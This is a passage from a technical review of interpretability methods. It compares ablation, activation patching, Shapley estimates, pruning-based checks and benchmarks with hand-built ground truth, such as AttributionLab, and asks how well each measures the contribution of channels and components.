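Later components may depend on the ablated component rather than repair the damage, in which case the drop exceeds the direct effect. Khemais derives a formula for the simplest case, an attention head followed by the MLP of its own layer. Ablating the head changes the MLP's input and so, in general, its output. To first order, the slope of the normalisation and MLP determines the size of the output change. On small transformers, Khemais compared predictions that hold the MLP's surviving output fixed with the scores of the edited network. In some tests the largest gap exceeded 10 points, on networks whose typical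 scores were between 4 and 9.

### When patching flips a decision and ablation does not

Khemais also proves that a component can be enough to flip a decision under patching while no single ablation flips it. The proof uses a score whose sign decides between answers A and B. Each component i adds β_i a_i to it. Let a_i(A) and a_i(B) be the component's activations on an input whose answer is A and on one whose answer is B. On the second input,

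patching component i changes the score by β_i (a_i(A) − a_i(B))

ablating component i changes the score by −β_i a_i(B)

Neither quantity limits the other. In Khemais's example with three components, the score is a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + 0.5. Each activation is −0.5 on the B input and 1 on the A input, so the scores are −1 and 3.5. Patching any one component into the B input raises its score from −1 to 0.5, which changes the answer to A. Ablating any one raises the score from −1 to −0.5, so the answer remains B.

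One component is enough to produce this result, although Khemais attributes it to redundancy. Suppose the score is a − 0.5, with the same two activations. The B input scores −1. Patching raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer, while ablation raises it to −0.5 and doesn't. Patching moves the score three times as far because it inserts evidence for A as well as removing the evidence for B, whereas ablation only removes the evidence for B. The score is linear, so the measured changes of 1.5 and 0.5 are both exact. They seem to contradict each other only if a researcher records whether the answer flips and ignores the score.

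Khemais found a milder version in a network trained to look up values in a list of key-value pairs. A marker indicates whether the query shows the key itself or a coded key that the network must decode first. In one small transformer, patching the first layer's MLP flipped the answer in 85% of 20 validation pairs, but ablating it left 57% of answers correct. The ablation removed only the directions in which the MLP's activations differed between the two formats, so a full ablation might have lowered accuracy further.

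Another of these networks shows that a single ablation can mislead. Ablating one attention head made the network give the wrongly decoded answer to 93% of the uncoded queries, which suggests that the head is essential for them. When Khemais also ablated the same layer's MLP, the network answered 99.7% of the uncoded queries correctly and failed on nearly all the coded ones. A natural reading is that the MLP does the decoding and the head prevents it when the key is not coded. On this reading, ablating the head alone caused errors because the MLP then decoded keys that were not coded. Only one of the five networks in this experiment showed such a reversal.

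### What removing several channels costs

Ablating channels in groups reveals redundancy that ablating them one at a time misses, but the number of groups grows quickly. The table gives the number of runs per image for a layer of 512 channels, not counting the run on the intact network.

| Procedure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Each channel alone | 512 |
| 2,000 random subsets | 2,000 |
| Greedy removal of 10 channels, measuring again each time | 5,075 |
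| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 51,200 |
| Every pair | 130,816 |
| Every group of 10 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

Estimating Shapley values, as in *Neuron Shapley*, takes 512 runs for each sampled order of restoring the channels. The number of orders needed depends on how much a channel's effect varies between them. For min(a₁ + a₂, 1), each channel's effect is 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half. The standard deviation is therefore 0.5, and 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05. Reducing that to 0.01 takes 2,500 orders, or 1.28 million runs. If 512 runs take 10 seconds, 100 orders take about 17 minutes per image and 2,500 take about seven hours.

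Removing random subsets of channels takes fewer runs. The experimenter records the score for each of many random subsets, then fits a regression of the score on which channels were present. If each channel is present half of the time, both channels in the example get the expected coefficient of 0.5. But a network that has lost half of a layer may no longer recognise anything. Keeping 95% of the channels disrupts the network less, but then both members of a pair are missing in only 0.25% of subsets, or about 5 of 2,000, and the expected coefficient falls to 0.05. As fewer channels are removed at a time, the results become more like those of single-channel ablation.

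A shortlist also saves runs, since testing every pair among 20 channels takes only 190. Plain activation is a safer way to choose the candidates, even though it predicts single drops poorly. Single drops and gradients should not be used, because both can be zero for exactly the channels that back each other up.

Ablating clusters of similar channels takes even less compute, since 50 clusters need only 50 runs. This suits layers near the input, where one peer often captures most of what a channel shares with all its peers. In the deepest layers, most channels overlap with ten or more peers, so any division into small clusters will separate related channels. These are also the layers that researchers usually compare with the class score.

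### Whether a small drop is the right answer

One can argue in defense of single-channel ablation that a drop of zero is correct for a redundant channel, because the network doesn't need that channel as long as its peers are there. Safaai and colleagues also distinguish between the information a channel carries about the task and whether the network still needs the channel. In their pruning experiments, scores based on signal strength and overlap preserved more accuracy than scores based on a channel's relation to the task, on all three networks. Averaged over different amounts of pruning, the best signal-and-overlap score led the best task-based score by 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points.

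The reply is right for someone who wants to delete one channel from one particular network, but its conclusion may not hold for another equally accurate network. When Safaai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a penalty on overlap, the average overlap fell by 67% while accuracy hardly changed (77.4% to 77.5%) in a single training run. They did not compare score drops with and without the penalty, but there is no reason to expect the same channels to be dispensable in both networks.

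The ablation score drop measures the effect of removing one channel at a time. If 200 channels each have a drop of zero, removing any one of them leaves the network's score unchanged, but removing all 200 together might still lower it.

Removing one channel at a time can miss the strongest evidence for a decision. Suppose ten channels respond to a dog's snout, each with an activation of 1, and later layers add up their responses to a maximum of 3. The score does not fall until eight of the ten channels are removed. Removing any one channel alone leaves the score unchanged, so an explanation based on single-channel drops would leave out the snout, even though it contributes 3 points to the score.

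## Checks that do not rely on single-channel ablation

Some attribution methods use ablation themselves. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) ablates the channels of a layer to measure how much each one matters for a class. It then uses the results as weights to combine the channels' activation maps into a picture of the important regions.

Testing those weights against single-channel score drops would compare score drops with score drops. If both sides used the same replacement value, the correlation would be 1 whether or not the drops measure contribution. For example, if two channels can each compensate for the loss of the other, both have a drop of zero. The picture would leave out both channels, and the correlation would still be 1. A correlation below 1 would be little more informative. If the method replaces channels with zeros and the reference replaces them with averages, the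 shortfall reflects only the difference between the two replacement values.

Gradient times activation is a milder case because it is a first-order approximation of the zero-ablation drop. A high correlation shows that the approximation is good, but not whether the drop should be the reference. That question requires other evidence. Researchers have tested whether the top-ranked channels predict the class, whether a network still works without the bottom-ranked ones, and whether attribution methods recover a known answer built into the network.

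### Predicting the class from a few filters

Dhamdhere and colleagues reasoned that a filter important for a class should also help recognise that class. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes: dogs, water vessels and two random sets, one of which contained matchsticks, meerkats, ruffed grouse, cheeseburgers and toasters. They took about 50 images per class, 30 for training and 20 for testing. They then did the following for each estimate.

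1. Compute the importance of every filter on the training images and combine the values for each class.
2. Keep the k filters with the highest combined value for any class.
3. Train a linear classifier that sees only those k filters.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test images, where guessing would give 20%.

The table sets the accuracy over all four sets beside each estimate's correlation with the score drop.

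| Estimate | Correlation with score drop | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.94% | 76.01% | 79.74% | 84.39% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.85% | 81.58% | 85.99% | 87.79% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | 48.50% | 62.23% | 71.37% | 72.50% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.52% | 48.51% | 55.81% | 60.45% |

Conductance and gradient times activation swap the top two ranks, while the two weaker estimates keep theirs. This ranking therefore agrees with the ablation test on which estimates are poor, but not on which is best.

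Conductance's lead is solid with five filters but doubtful with twenty. The percentages are consistent with 82 test images for the water vessels and 84 for one random set, so the four sets probably had around 330 images in all. With that many images, the 12-point lead with five filters is about three standard errors, and the 3.4-point lead with twenty is little more than one.

The reversal has at least three possible reasons, and the experiment does not separate them. One is that some filters are always on. Suppose a filter has an activation of 4 on every image, including the black image from which conductance starts, and the score is linear in it with a weight of 1. Zero ablation lowers the score by 4, and gradient times activation also gives 4. Conductance gives 0, because the activation is the same at both ends of the path. A filter that never changes gives the classifier no information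 about the image, so conductance is the better measure of the filter's importance here, even though gradient times activation predicts the ablation perfectly.

Saturation could have the same effect. In the earlier example of min(a₁ + a₂, 1), the drop and the gradient are both 0 for each filter, but each has a conductance of 0.5. Either filter may predict the class very well on its own. The classifier depends on the information in a filter, regardless of whether the original network had a second copy.

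The third reason is that the ablation test used ten filters per image, whereas the selection test ranks all 5,484. A filter outside those ten with an inflated estimate does not affect the correlation, but it can take one of only five places in the classifier.

The selection test is also biased, because it favors varied sets of filters. If the five most important filters all respond to snouts, an estimate that correctly ranks them at the top will produce a classifier that cannot distinguish between classes without snouts. A filter can also predict a class well without having much influence on the network's score for it. The result is good evidence that correlation with ablation doesn't establish which estimate is best for every purpose, but weaker evidence that conductance measures contribution better.

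### A good correlation and a bad pruning order

Pruning is a more practical check, since if a method correctly identifies the important filters, removing the others should reduce accuracy very little. In a 2019 study by Molchanov and colleagues, Optimal Brain Damage had a Spearman correlation of 0.901 with the oracle over all layers of ResNet-18, close to the 0.924 of their own first-order estimate, but it performed poorly when they used it to prune the network without retraining.

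The discrepancy comes from the sign of the estimates. Optimal Brain Damage multiplies a squared weight by a second derivative of the loss. Its inventors expected these derivatives to be positive in a trained network, so that removing any weight would raise the loss. In deep networks some of the derivatives are negative, which makes the corresponding estimates negative too. Molchanov and colleagues squared the estimates when computing the correlation, to match their squared oracle, but pruned with the signed values, as the original method prescribes.

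Suppose the estimated changes in loss from removing three filters are −0.3, 0.01 and 0.2, and the actual changes are 0.3, 0.01 and 0.2. After squaring, the two lists are identical and their correlation is 1. But pruning by the signed estimates removes the first filter first, because −0.3 is the lowest value, even though removing it raises the loss most. Molchanov and colleagues say that removing filters with negative values makes the network unstable, but they don't report how often the sign was wrong.

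On LeNet3, a small network with two convolutional layers, Optimal Brain Damage pruned about as well as the oracle, so a test on that network alone would not have revealed the problem. The two checks do agree on the best estimate for ResNet-18. A second-order version of the paper's method had the highest correlation, 0.957, and pruned better than the first-order version.

An oracle measured only once, before pruning, agrees perfectly with single-filter ablation by definition, yet it pruned worse than an oracle measured again after each round. A perfect correlation with the initial ablation drops is therefore not enough when many filters are to be removed.

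### After retraining

People usually retrain a network after pruning it, so Feng and colleagues compared the loss right after pruning with performance after retraining. They trained about 37,000 models, usually removing half of each pruned layer. Their threshold of 0.2 for Kendall's τ becomes −0.2 when accuracy is the outcome, since a lower loss should lead to higher accuracy.

The smallest network, LeNet5-Mini, has ten filters per layer, few enough to try every combination. The closest Feng and colleagues came to single-filter ablation was removing two of the ten filters from one layer, which gave a τ between −0.60 and −0.76, depending on the layer. With half of the first layer's filters removed, τ was −0.51, and with 80% removed it was +0.24, the wrong sign. Removing half of the filters in all three convolutional layers gave −0.14. In this network, the loss after pruning is therefore informative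 when few filters are removed, but becomes less so as more are removed.

On larger networks, they sampled combinations at random. The coefficients were 0.02 for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet18 on ImageNet. None meets the criterion. For VGG19, 71.2% of the sampled networks ended up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss after pruning. The share was 25.3% for ResNet56 and 36.9% for ResNet18, so choosing by loss still did better than choosing at random on those two networks.

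Feng and colleagues also pruned ViT-B/16, an image transformer, in ten random ways. In 26 of the 45 pairs, the version with the lower loss after pruning had the lower final accuracy. However, all ten losses were between 6.98 and 7.07, and a network that gives equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.91. The pruned transformers were therefore no better than guessing by this measure, and the tiny differences between their losses could hardly have predicted final accuracy. For TinyLLaVA-3.1B, a model that answers questions about images, there were only four pruned versions, with final averages less than half a point apart.

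Feng and colleagues attribute the failures to harder tasks and more complex networks. In their experiments on LeNet5-Mini, the correlation weakened when they made the network deeper or wider, or replaced handwritten digits with harder images. As a remedy, they measured accuracy after a tenth of the normal retraining, and it was highly correlated with the final accuracy.

None of this is strong evidence against the score drop as a measure of contribution, because retraining changes the network. Suppose a score depends only on channel 1, and channel 2 carries the same information but has a weight of zero. Ablating channel 1 removes the whole score, but retraining can then restore it by raising the weight of channel 2. The drop still correctly measured channel 1's contribution in the original network, which is the network that an explanation of the decision is about. The outcome after retraining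 would be more relevant to a claim about what the task requires.

Feng and colleagues accept that using the loss to choose which weights to prune still works for methods that do not retrain the model. They cite SparseGPT, which prunes language models using a Taylor expansion of this kind and does better than deleting the smallest weights.

### A network built by hand

Nobody knows which features a trained network really uses, so there is no true answer to compare an attribution with. One way round this is to design images in which only certain features indicate the class, train a network on them, and treat those features as the truth. The risk is that the network may not use all of them. *AttributionLab* demonstrates this with a network trained to tell two images apart, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network was right 100% of the time on both images, and equally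 so when shown only the edge objects. It did no better than chance when shown only the central objects, so half of the features treated as the truth had played no part in its decisions.

*AttributionLab* therefore sets the weights by hand as well. Its main network names the most common foreground colour in an image. The first layers detect colours with ReLUs. For whole numbers,

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

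is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

is 1 only if x equals N. A pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b matches the colour (R, G, B) if

ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2) = 1

which requires all three values to match. Later layers count the matching pixels, the count for each colour is its class score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The truth follows from the construction. Each pixel of the winning colour contributes +1, each pixel of another foreground colour −1 and each background pixel 0.

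The network also has an optional flaw that imitates how a trained network responds to unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels activate for any colour that is neither a foreground colour nor the background, and random connections carry their output into the counting layers. The tests replace pixels with black, (0, 0, 0), which is a common default. Black looks almost identical to the very dark grey background, (20, 20, 20), but it activates the extra channels.

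*AttributionLab* ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the ground truth and by three tests that change pixels and measure the effect on the output, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The tests were insertion, Sensitivity-n and deletion, which removes pixels in order of their attributed importance. The last row of the table is for a simpler network, which counts white pixels and returns the remainder when that count is divided by 30.

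| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, with reaction to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Colours, without that reaction | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| White pixels, remainder | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All three tests did worse when the replacement colour was unfamiliar to the network. The exact figures in the first row are uncertain, because recomputing them from the appendix's ranks of the eight methods gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02. With either set of figures, the tests did not reliably identify the best method.

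The near-perfect figures in the last row are largely circular. Suppose an image has 100 white pixels, so the output is 10. Blacking out a patch with 12 of them leaves 88, and the output rises to 28. Removing 30 white pixels instead leaves the output unchanged. Because ordinary output changes are misleading here, the experimenters changed the tests to remove one pixel at a time and count the steps at which the output changed. That count equals the number of white pixels removed, which is also the ground truth used for comparison.

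*AttributionLab* also tests ablation as an attribution method, in the form of occlusion, which covers one small patch of the image at a time and records the change in the score. The pass mark is an F1 score of 0.5, where 1 means that a method found all the relevant pixels and no others. Occlusion and integrated gradients both failed with black as the replacement and passed with the true background colour. Of all these checks, this one gives the clearest evidence that a poor replacement value can make ablation fail even when the mechanism is simple and fully known.

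### Designed images with trained networks

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, returned to trained networks, which are more realistic, to compare tests. They pasted filled or empty circles, squares and triangles onto crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the networks could not identify the class from the background. They trained two older convolutional networks and two recent architectures to about 99% accuracy and used the shape's pixels as the ground truth.

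They then applied ten attribution methods and correlated each test's scores with the maps' similarity to the truth. Average Drop, a widely used test, had the lowest correlation. It keeps the regions that a map highlights, suppresses the rest, and measures how much confidence the network loses. A map that highlights the entire image gets a perfect score because the test then suppresses nothing.

ROAD did better. It removes the most important pixels and, separately, the least important ones, then compares the effects on the model's output. It fills the gaps with values blended from the surrounding pixels, which look more natural than black. ARCC, a new measure that combines ROAD with a penalty for large highlighted areas and a check of the map's stability, had the highest correlation on the shapes.

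The dataset partly explains that win, because its images include very small shapes, which suit a measure that penalises large areas. On FunnyBirds, another set of artificial images, ROAD and ARCC did about equally well. FunnyBirds also relies partly on ablation, since one component of its score correlates the importance of a bird's parts with the change in output when those parts are removed.

The poor result for Average Drop is little evidence about single-channel score drops, because Average Drop keeps the important features, whereas ablation removes one of them. The experiment also assumes that the networks' decisions match the designed truth, which Domeniconi and colleagues call a reasonable assumption. That is fair for the shape as a whole, since equal backgrounds and 99% accuracy make it likely that the networks relied on the shapes, but doubtful for individual pixels. A network could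 recognise a square by its corners, and a map that highlighted only the corners would then be correct but score lower.

### From pixels in small networks to channels in large ones

*AttributionLab* points out that a single failure on a hand-built network refutes the claim that an attribution method works on every network of that kind, but a pass doesn't prove that it works on the others. A failure also doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. One of the paper's networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, comparable in size to a small trained network, but the paper acknowledges that its designs do not fully resemble trained ones. It does not test transformers.

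These experiments also provide a known true answer only for pixels, so they don't test the channels inside the network. The colour-counting network would make a channel test easy to run. Suppose an image has 300 red pixels. The red channel is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the score for red is the channel's sum, 300. Replacing the channel with zeros gives a drop of 300, which is its whole contribution. Replacing it with its spatial mean gives a drop of 0, and replacing it with a dataset mean gives a drop of 300 minus the average number of red pixels per image.

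Zero ablation is guaranteed to give the right answer here because the class score is a plain sum. A harder test would need redundancy, such as a second red detector and a later layer that ignores any surplus. Even knowing every weight of such a network, its builder would still have to choose between score drops and Shapley values to say how much each detector contributed.
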